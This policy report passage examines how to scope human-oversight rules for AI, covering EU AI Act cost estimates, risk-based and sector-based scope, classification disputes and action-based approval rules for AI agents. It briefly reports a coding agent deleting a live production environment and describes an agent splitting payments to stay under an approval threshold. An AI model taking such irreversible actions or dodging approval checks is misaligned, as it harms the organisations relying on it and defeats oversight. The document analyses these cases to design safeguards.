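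The public argument was mostly about the Act's overall cost. Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated that the Act would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025, as Portfolio Adviser reported. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, warned that profits at an average small or medium-sized firm, with a turnover of €10 million and a 10% margin, would fall by 40%, which implies a cost of about €400,000.

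Both figures rely heavily on the cost of setting up a quality management system, the internal procedures a company uses to keep its products compliant. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said that including this cost would be misleading because most companies making AI already had such a system. Whoever was right, the dispute is poor evidence that human oversight itself is expensive. Small firms could still struggle, because they have less revenue to cover a fixed cost. The consultancy Intellera (2022) estimated costs for smaller firms separately because of this concern.

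Scope has a bigger effect on the total cost. The study's higher market forecast implies about 390,000 AI systems in the EU in 2025. Overseeing all of them at €7,764 each would cost about €3 billion a year. Overseeing only the high-risk systems, which the Commission assumed in 2021 to be 5% to 15% of the total, would cost €150 million to €450 million a year. The forecast is old and a universal rule could require much less for low-risk systems, so the comparison gives an upper limit on how much covering every system would add to the cost.

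### Newer estimates and when review pays

Few newer estimates exist for the EU Act. An undated guide from Standard Intelligence, a vendor, puts the cost at €55,000 to €110,000 a year per system for a small organisation. That is roughly two to four times the Commission's figure for all five requirements, but the two estimates cover different sets of compliance tasks, and a vendor has an interest in making compliance look demanding.

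Recent research on AI agents measures the work of oversight as the share of outputs that people must review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's outputs and 29.6% of the other's to reach a 76% reliability target. If the bank faced the same choice, the difference would be about 480 hours of review a year. It should therefore ask suppliers how well their models identify doubtful cases, as well as how accurate they are.

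Whether review is worth its cost depends on the error rate, the harm from an error and the reviewer's chance of catching it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example with financial briefs. Checking every line takes 27 minutes and a missed error costs ten hours, so a full check pays only if the error rate is above 4.5%. (The paper tested this on an AI reviewer, which checked more as the error rate rose, but not in the way the theory predicted.)

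For the bank, suppose that reviewing a loan application takes five minutes and a wrong decision does harm equivalent to ten hours' work. A reviewer who catches every error is worthwhile if the model is wrong more than 0.8% of the time. A reviewer who catches only 39% of errors, like the programmers in the coding experiment, is worthwhile only if the model is wrong more than 2.1% of the time. For the clothing shop's chatbot, suppose that reading a conversation takes a minute and a wrong answer might waste ten minutes of a customer's time. The reviewer who catches 39% of errors would then be worthwhile only if more than a quarter of the answers were wrong.

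## Choosing a scope when drafting a rule

A legislator or standards body drafting a human oversight rule must decide which harm to prevent, which systems to cover, whether to use a fixed list or an open test, who classifies a system, who can contest the classification, and how to keep the list up to date. AI agents complicate most of these choices because they act across many fields.

### Which harm to prevent

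Choosing a scope starts with the harm because the harm determines what an overseer would have to do. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea*, describe a woman in Serbia who lost her welfare benefits because a government system counted donations for her daughter's funeral, about €170, as regular income. Checking a monthly sample of cases would probably have missed hers. She needed someone to consider her circumstances and restore her benefits, so the scope of a rule meant to help people like her should depend on how a decision affects the individual.

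Other harms call for different oversight and a different scope test:

| Harm | Oversight that could prevent it | What scope should depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Software ignores someone's unusual circumstances | A person reconsiders the case | Effect on the individual |
| A hiring tool rejects more women than equally qualified men | Someone compares many decisions | Field of use |
| A machine injures a worker | A stop control, if there is time to use it | Type of product |
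| An agent deletes records or pays the wrong person | Approval beforehand | The action |

A human overseer can't help when a machine can injure someone faster than a person can react. In such cases, the drafter should require testing or an automatic fail-safe, or ban the use.

South Korea has a rule aimed at the first harm. Under its General Act on Public Administration, an agency may fully automate a decision only if the law leaves it no discretion. Software could therefore issue a fixed fine but not decide whether hardship justifies waiving it. This test is fairly easy to apply, because officials usually know whether they have a choice. But it covers only full automation, so it wouldn't have protected the Serbian woman, because the system used in her case relied on social workers to review its entries.

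### The case for universal scope

A universal rule leaves no gaps between categories, gives organisations no reason to relabel a system, and covers uses that nobody foresaw. The EU wrote its Act before AI agents were widely used. Of the six instruments, only the NIST framework clearly covers the furniture wholesaler's software agent.

The main difficulty is enforcement. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that Germany's draft law proposed 100 full-time posts for its national AI authority. Such authorities will also have to run a test environment and a help desk for businesses. If they had to check every AI system in the country as well, they could give very little time to the dangerous ones.

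Supporters of a universal duty can reply that it doesn't need routine inspections. The UK's competition authority, for example, expects businesses to have people regularly review how their AI agents perform, as part of complying with existing consumer law (Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*). It can act on complaints without first classifying each agent by risk. This is a good answer if the duty is light, but a demanding duty would still make a small firm spend as much on overseeing its spellchecker as its hiring software.

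Universal scope also wouldn't end every argument about classification. Organisations could still dispute whether a spreadsheet is AI, or how much oversight is enough.

### The case for risk-based scope

A risk-based rule directs effort to the systems most likely to do harm. This matters most to small firms. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that overseeing one high-risk system would cost about €7,800 a year. At that rate, a firm with ten AI tools, one of them high-risk, would spend about €7,800 a year under a risk-based rule and about €78,000 if it had to oversee all ten to the same standard.

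CCIA, a technology trade association, wants South Korea to regulate only systems that businesses intend for high-risk uses. It argues that a general-purpose system with mostly harmless uses could otherwise count as high-impact, and that the cost of compliance would discourage innovation.

The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to predict which uses are dangerous. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that legislators and the Commission set the EU's classes by assessing risk in the abstract. Systems in the lowest class have only voluntary codes to follow, so the Act's mandatory requirements don't protect people from a dangerous use that nobody predicted.

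Assessing each system individually would be more accurate, but the company selling it would usually do the assessment and would have an interest in finding a low risk. A general class at least applies equally to competitors, who can know about it before they start building. Risk-based scope therefore seems the best choice for expensive duties, provided regulators can add classes to the list.

### The case for sector-specific scope

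ITIF, a US think tank, argues that sector ministries should design and enforce AI rules because they have the expertise. A health ministry understands medical AI, and a financial regulator understands algorithmic trading. A central regulator's knowledge is broad but shallow, so its rules are likely to be too rigid for safe systems and too weak for dangerous ones. (ITIF would still have a central body set the national AI strategy.) Sector rules can also be clearer, such as those that reserve prescribing for physicians.

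A drafter who wants more human oversight may not get it by leaving the rules to ministries. ITIF wants ministries to set measurable outcomes, so a health ministry might limit how many tumours an AI system can miss but not require a radiologist to check each scan.

Many systems also cross sectors. In March 2026, the UK's regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications jointly published *The Future of Agentic AI* through the DRCF, because AI agents raised questions for all four. Regulators can cooperate, and a legislature can name a default regulator for systems that no sector regulator covers. But cooperation takes staff time, and it doesn't help a rejected job applicant if no regulator has a rule on hiring. Sector rules therefore work better alongside a general law than in place of one.

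### Combining a light duty with heavier ones

A drafter can combine kinds of scope, for example by giving every system a light duty and adding heavier duties above a threshold. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) proposes this for agents on hosting platforms. Every agent would have a log that nobody can alter and a way to refer problems to a person, and regulated industries could opt for stricter levels of compliance. A legislator would probably want to make the stricter levels compulsory, because the organisations that most need them might not volunteer.

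China has adopted a similar structure. Its May 2026 policy on agents calls for measures such as registration, testing and product recalls in sensitive sectors. For lower-risk uses, such as entertainment and office work, it relies mainly on self-assessment, reporting and industry self-regulation. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates the policy in full.

According to 김, Kang Ji-won told the November seminar that some South Korean companies are considering managing services that could harm consumers as a "medium-risk" group, even if the law doesn't class those services as high-impact. This suggests that the line between regulated and unregulated systems is too sharp even for some of the businesses it benefits.

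A light duty for everyone limits the damage from a wrong classification. If the recruitment firm wrongly decided that its software was low-risk, someone would still be responsible for it and able to switch it off. But the duty could become a form that nobody reads. A drafter could reduce this risk by requiring very little and making compliance easy to test. For instance, an inspector could ask the responsible person to stop the system and see whether they can.

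### A right to human review for anyone seriously affected

A rule can also combine a risk-based duty for organisations with a right to human review for anyone seriously affected by an AI decision. This right depends on how the decision affected the person, so applying it doesn't require predicting which systems are dangerous. An early version of Brazil's AI bill took this approach.

South Korea's data protection law lets people refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or obligations, or ask for an explanation of it. Chang and colleagues warn that people also need a way to appeal partly automated decisions, because officials may still rely on the software. A drafter should therefore avoid limiting the right to "solely" automated decisions, because a token human signature could then remove it.

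The right to request a review can't replace oversight by the organisation, because people use it only after a decision has harmed them. However, their requests can help the organisation decide what to check, so the two work well together.

### A fixed list or an open test

With a fixed list, businesses know in advance what the law covers. Kang wants South Korea's law to specify the tasks it covers so that companies can predict whether it applies to them, but doesn't want it to treat every AI system that sets insurance premiums or trades shares as high-impact.

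Lists also leave things out. Chang and colleagues say it is unclear whether South Korea's list covers emotion recognition, AI that helps courts decide cases, or AI that influences elections. Even a detailed list can be hard to apply. Gardhouse and colleagues ask whether an agent that trains a company's own staff counts as vocational training under the EU Act, and whether an agent that analyses leases becomes high-risk when someone uses it in a court case.

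An open test, such as "significant effect on a person's rights", would cover most of these uses, but businesses would have less certainty and would spend more on legal advice. The US memo M-25-21 combines a list with an open test.

That combination is easier to justify for government agencies than for private companies, which may face fines for guessing wrong. A legislature could allow immediate fines only for listed uses. For other uses that met the open test, the regulator would first have to give companies written notice and time to comply. Some people would be unprotected until the notice arrived, but the law could still reach uses that its drafters missed.

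### Who classifies a system

The company that makes or uses a system knows the most about it and can classify it quickly, but the company has an interest in avoiding the oversight duty. A regulator is more independent but slower. Under South Korea's draft decree, the ministry had 30 days to answer a business that asked whether its system was high-impact, and could take 30 more in complex cases. A business that disagreed could ask again within ten days and wait up to another 30 days.

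CCIA considered this too slow. It asked for either a faster answer, perhaps within 15 days, for systems that clearly weren't high-impact, or protection from liability for businesses that went ahead on a reasonable judgment while they waited. The faster answer seems a good idea because it would give officials more time for difficult cases. The protection from liability goes too far unless it covers only fines. A bank that reasonably misjudged its loan model shouldn't be fined, but it should still have to reconsider the loans it refused in the meantime.

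Self-classification with checks by a regulator is probably the only practical option for a broad law. National authorities in the EU can examine a system that its provider has classified as not high-risk. To do this well, they need staff who understand the technology, and such staff are expensive. Gardhouse and colleagues put base pay for senior technical staff at the EU's AI Office at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $241,000 to $422,000 at the European offices of leading AI companies. A legislature that relies on self-classification should therefore fund the checks in the same law.

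### Who can contest the classification

Laws tend to deal more fully with a business's claim that its system is out of scope than with an applicant's or patient's claim that it is in scope. South Korea's draft decree gave businesses a second review with a deadline. People affected can report violations and complain to the ministry, but the Act gives them no specific remedy.

The EU Act also lets people complain to national authorities but gives them no right to sue for a breach of the Act. They may still be able to sue under other EU laws. A right to sue would help people whose complaints the authorities ignored, and it would probably make companies classify their systems more carefully. But courts might reach conflicting decisions about the same software, and small firms could face claims they couldn't afford to defend.

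A reasonable compromise would let anyone affected by a system ask the regulator to review its classification. The regulator would have to give a reasoned answer by a deadline, and the person could challenge that answer in court. One decision would then settle the system's classification for everyone.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on penalties and oversight, notes that until the EU's high-risk duties begin in late 2027, only contracts can settle whether a human fallback is real. A contract may help the recruitment firm if the software's maker promised it a working override. But a rejected applicant normally can't enforce that contract, so it is a poor substitute for a right to contest the decision.

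### How to keep the list up to date

A legislature can amend the list itself or let a regulator do it. Legislators have more democratic authority and are better placed to decide questions such as whether police may use a new technology. Regulators can act faster but may add uses under pressure from campaigners or remove them under pressure from industry. Requiring regulators to consult the public and publish their evidence reduces both risks. Jeong Jun-hwa of South Korea's National Assembly Research Service would also require an assessment of the social and economic effects before any new AI rule (김).

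Each system's classification also needs updating. ITIF points out that neither South Korea's Act nor its draft decree specified whether businesses must repeat their assessment every year, after a major update, or never. A fixed interval is simple, but a system can change suddenly between assessments. A better rule would require a new assessment whenever a system gets a new purpose or new powers, with a yearly check to catch any changes that were missed.

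### Why AI agents fit badly

Nannini, Smith and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that the EU Act doesn't define agents separately, because it regulates AI systems whatever their design. The Act therefore covers most agents, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it fits them badly. A provider classifies a system by its intended purpose before selling it, but an agent's risks depend largely on the tools and permissions it gets later.

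Suppose the wholesaler gives its stock-control agent access to staff records. The agent reorders chairs, which needs little oversight. Later the same day, a manager asks it to suggest which warehouse workers to dismiss, which is a high-risk use. A single risk classification for the agent would either burden the reordering with unnecessary oversight or leave the dismissal suggestions with too little.

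California and New York base their stricter duties for advanced AI on the developer's characteristics rather than the system's use. This avoids arguments about intended purpose, but Gardhouse and colleagues warn that laws limited to large developers may miss capable agents from smaller ones.

A law could also define its scope by the agent's degree of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels and treats the choice of level as a deliberate design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities. The levels help a developer decide when an agent should consult its user, but they are a weak test of danger. An agent that works alone but can only read public web pages may be safer than one that often consults its user but can empty a bank account.

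Timing also causes the dilemma that Jeong described in Seoul: approving every step removes much of the benefit, but checking afterwards may be too late. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) reports, for example, that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, deleted a live production environment in December 2025. A review the next morning could have found the cause but not prevented the deletion.

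*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every action to a reviewer would meet the letter of Article 14 but defeat its purpose. A stop button doesn't fully solve the problem either. Gardhouse and colleagues note that an automatic shutdown works only if someone has anticipated what should trigger it, and that some actions are irreversible.

### Tying oversight to the action

The most detailed plan for requiring approval only for certain actions, as Jeong suggested, is voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to require human approval for:

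- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision about someone's healthcare
- irreversible actions, such as making payments, sending messages or permanently deleting data
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal
- anything else the user specifies, such as purchases above a certain amount.

The framework describes how the Chinese technology company Tencent sets different approval rules for different actions by its coding agent, CodeBuddy. The agent can read files without approval, but by default it needs permission to edit them, and that permission lasts for one session. Permission to run a command can last for a whole project. This saves time but could let through a harmful variation of the command, so CodeBuddy asks again if a command looks suspicious, even if the user has approved a similar one.

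Several governments and legislators are moving in the same direction. China's policy on agents distinguishes decisions that only the user can make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent can make alone. In August 2026, China's state-backed payment association issued the country's first industry guidelines for payments by agents, which include a "know your agent" mechanism to reduce risks such as unauthorised transactions (Caixin, *China Pioneers ‘Know Your Agent’ Rules for AI Payments*, 2026).

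Two legislative proposals would limit the authority of AI agents. A South Korean bill from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and eleven colleagues would require businesses to set the limits of an agent's authority in advance, 안 reported. In the US, Senator Mark Warner's draft bill would require agents that represent users to register with the Federal Trade Commission and keep real-time records of what they do. The permission users give an agent would have to be limited in scope and revocable, according to DLA Piper (2026).

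For the wholesaler's agent, a rule based on actions might look like this:

| What the agent does | What the rule could require |
|---|---|
| Reads stock records | A log, but no approval |
| Reorders goods from known suppliers | A monthly spending limit instead of approval for each order |
| Pays a new supplier or exceeds the limit | Approval before the payment |
| Permanently deletes stock records | Approval before the deletion |
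| Tries to open staff records for the first time | A block until someone decides whether it needs them |
| Recommends which workers to dismiss | The full duties for high-risk AI |

The last row shows the main limit of this approach. To recommend dismissals, the agent only has to read some files and write a list, and neither action looks dangerous. A rule based on actions can therefore supplement a rule based on effects but can't replace it.

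Drafters also have to decide how to count actions. If payments above €1,000 needed approval, an agent could still make ten payments of €900 without approval. A limit on total spending works better, and the payments industry already has tools for it. Freshfields (2026) describes prepaid "AI wallets" that let an agent spend up to a fixed budget without approval for each transaction. But the Bank of England's Sarah Breeden has named consent for multiple transactions as one of the biggest issues that agents raise for payment rules (Pinsent Masons).

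Too broad a list of actions would bring back the problem of approving everything. IMDA's example of sending messages, read literally, would require the clothing shop to approve every chatbot reply. A binding rule should be narrower, perhaps covering messages that commit the organisation to something or go to many people at once.

Other companies also need to know when they are dealing with an agent. Lawfare reported that when a Chinese smartphone with the Doubao AI agent appeared, banks couldn't distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. A bank that can't tell them apart can't apply a special rule to payments by agents. Registration could help, but only if agents have to identify themselves each time they act.

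A rule of this kind would need to place duties on both the provider and the deployer. The provider would have to build an agent that can pause before a listed action, and the deployer would decide who approves the action and set the spending limits. Nannini and colleagues say a provider should start by listing everything its agent can do, the data and systems it uses, and the people it affects. That list would also be a good basis for deciding which actions need approval.

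The rule should also cover what happens when nobody answers a request for approval. IMDA advises organisations to refuse the action by default. Otherwise, an agent could delete a database without approval because the person on call was asleep.
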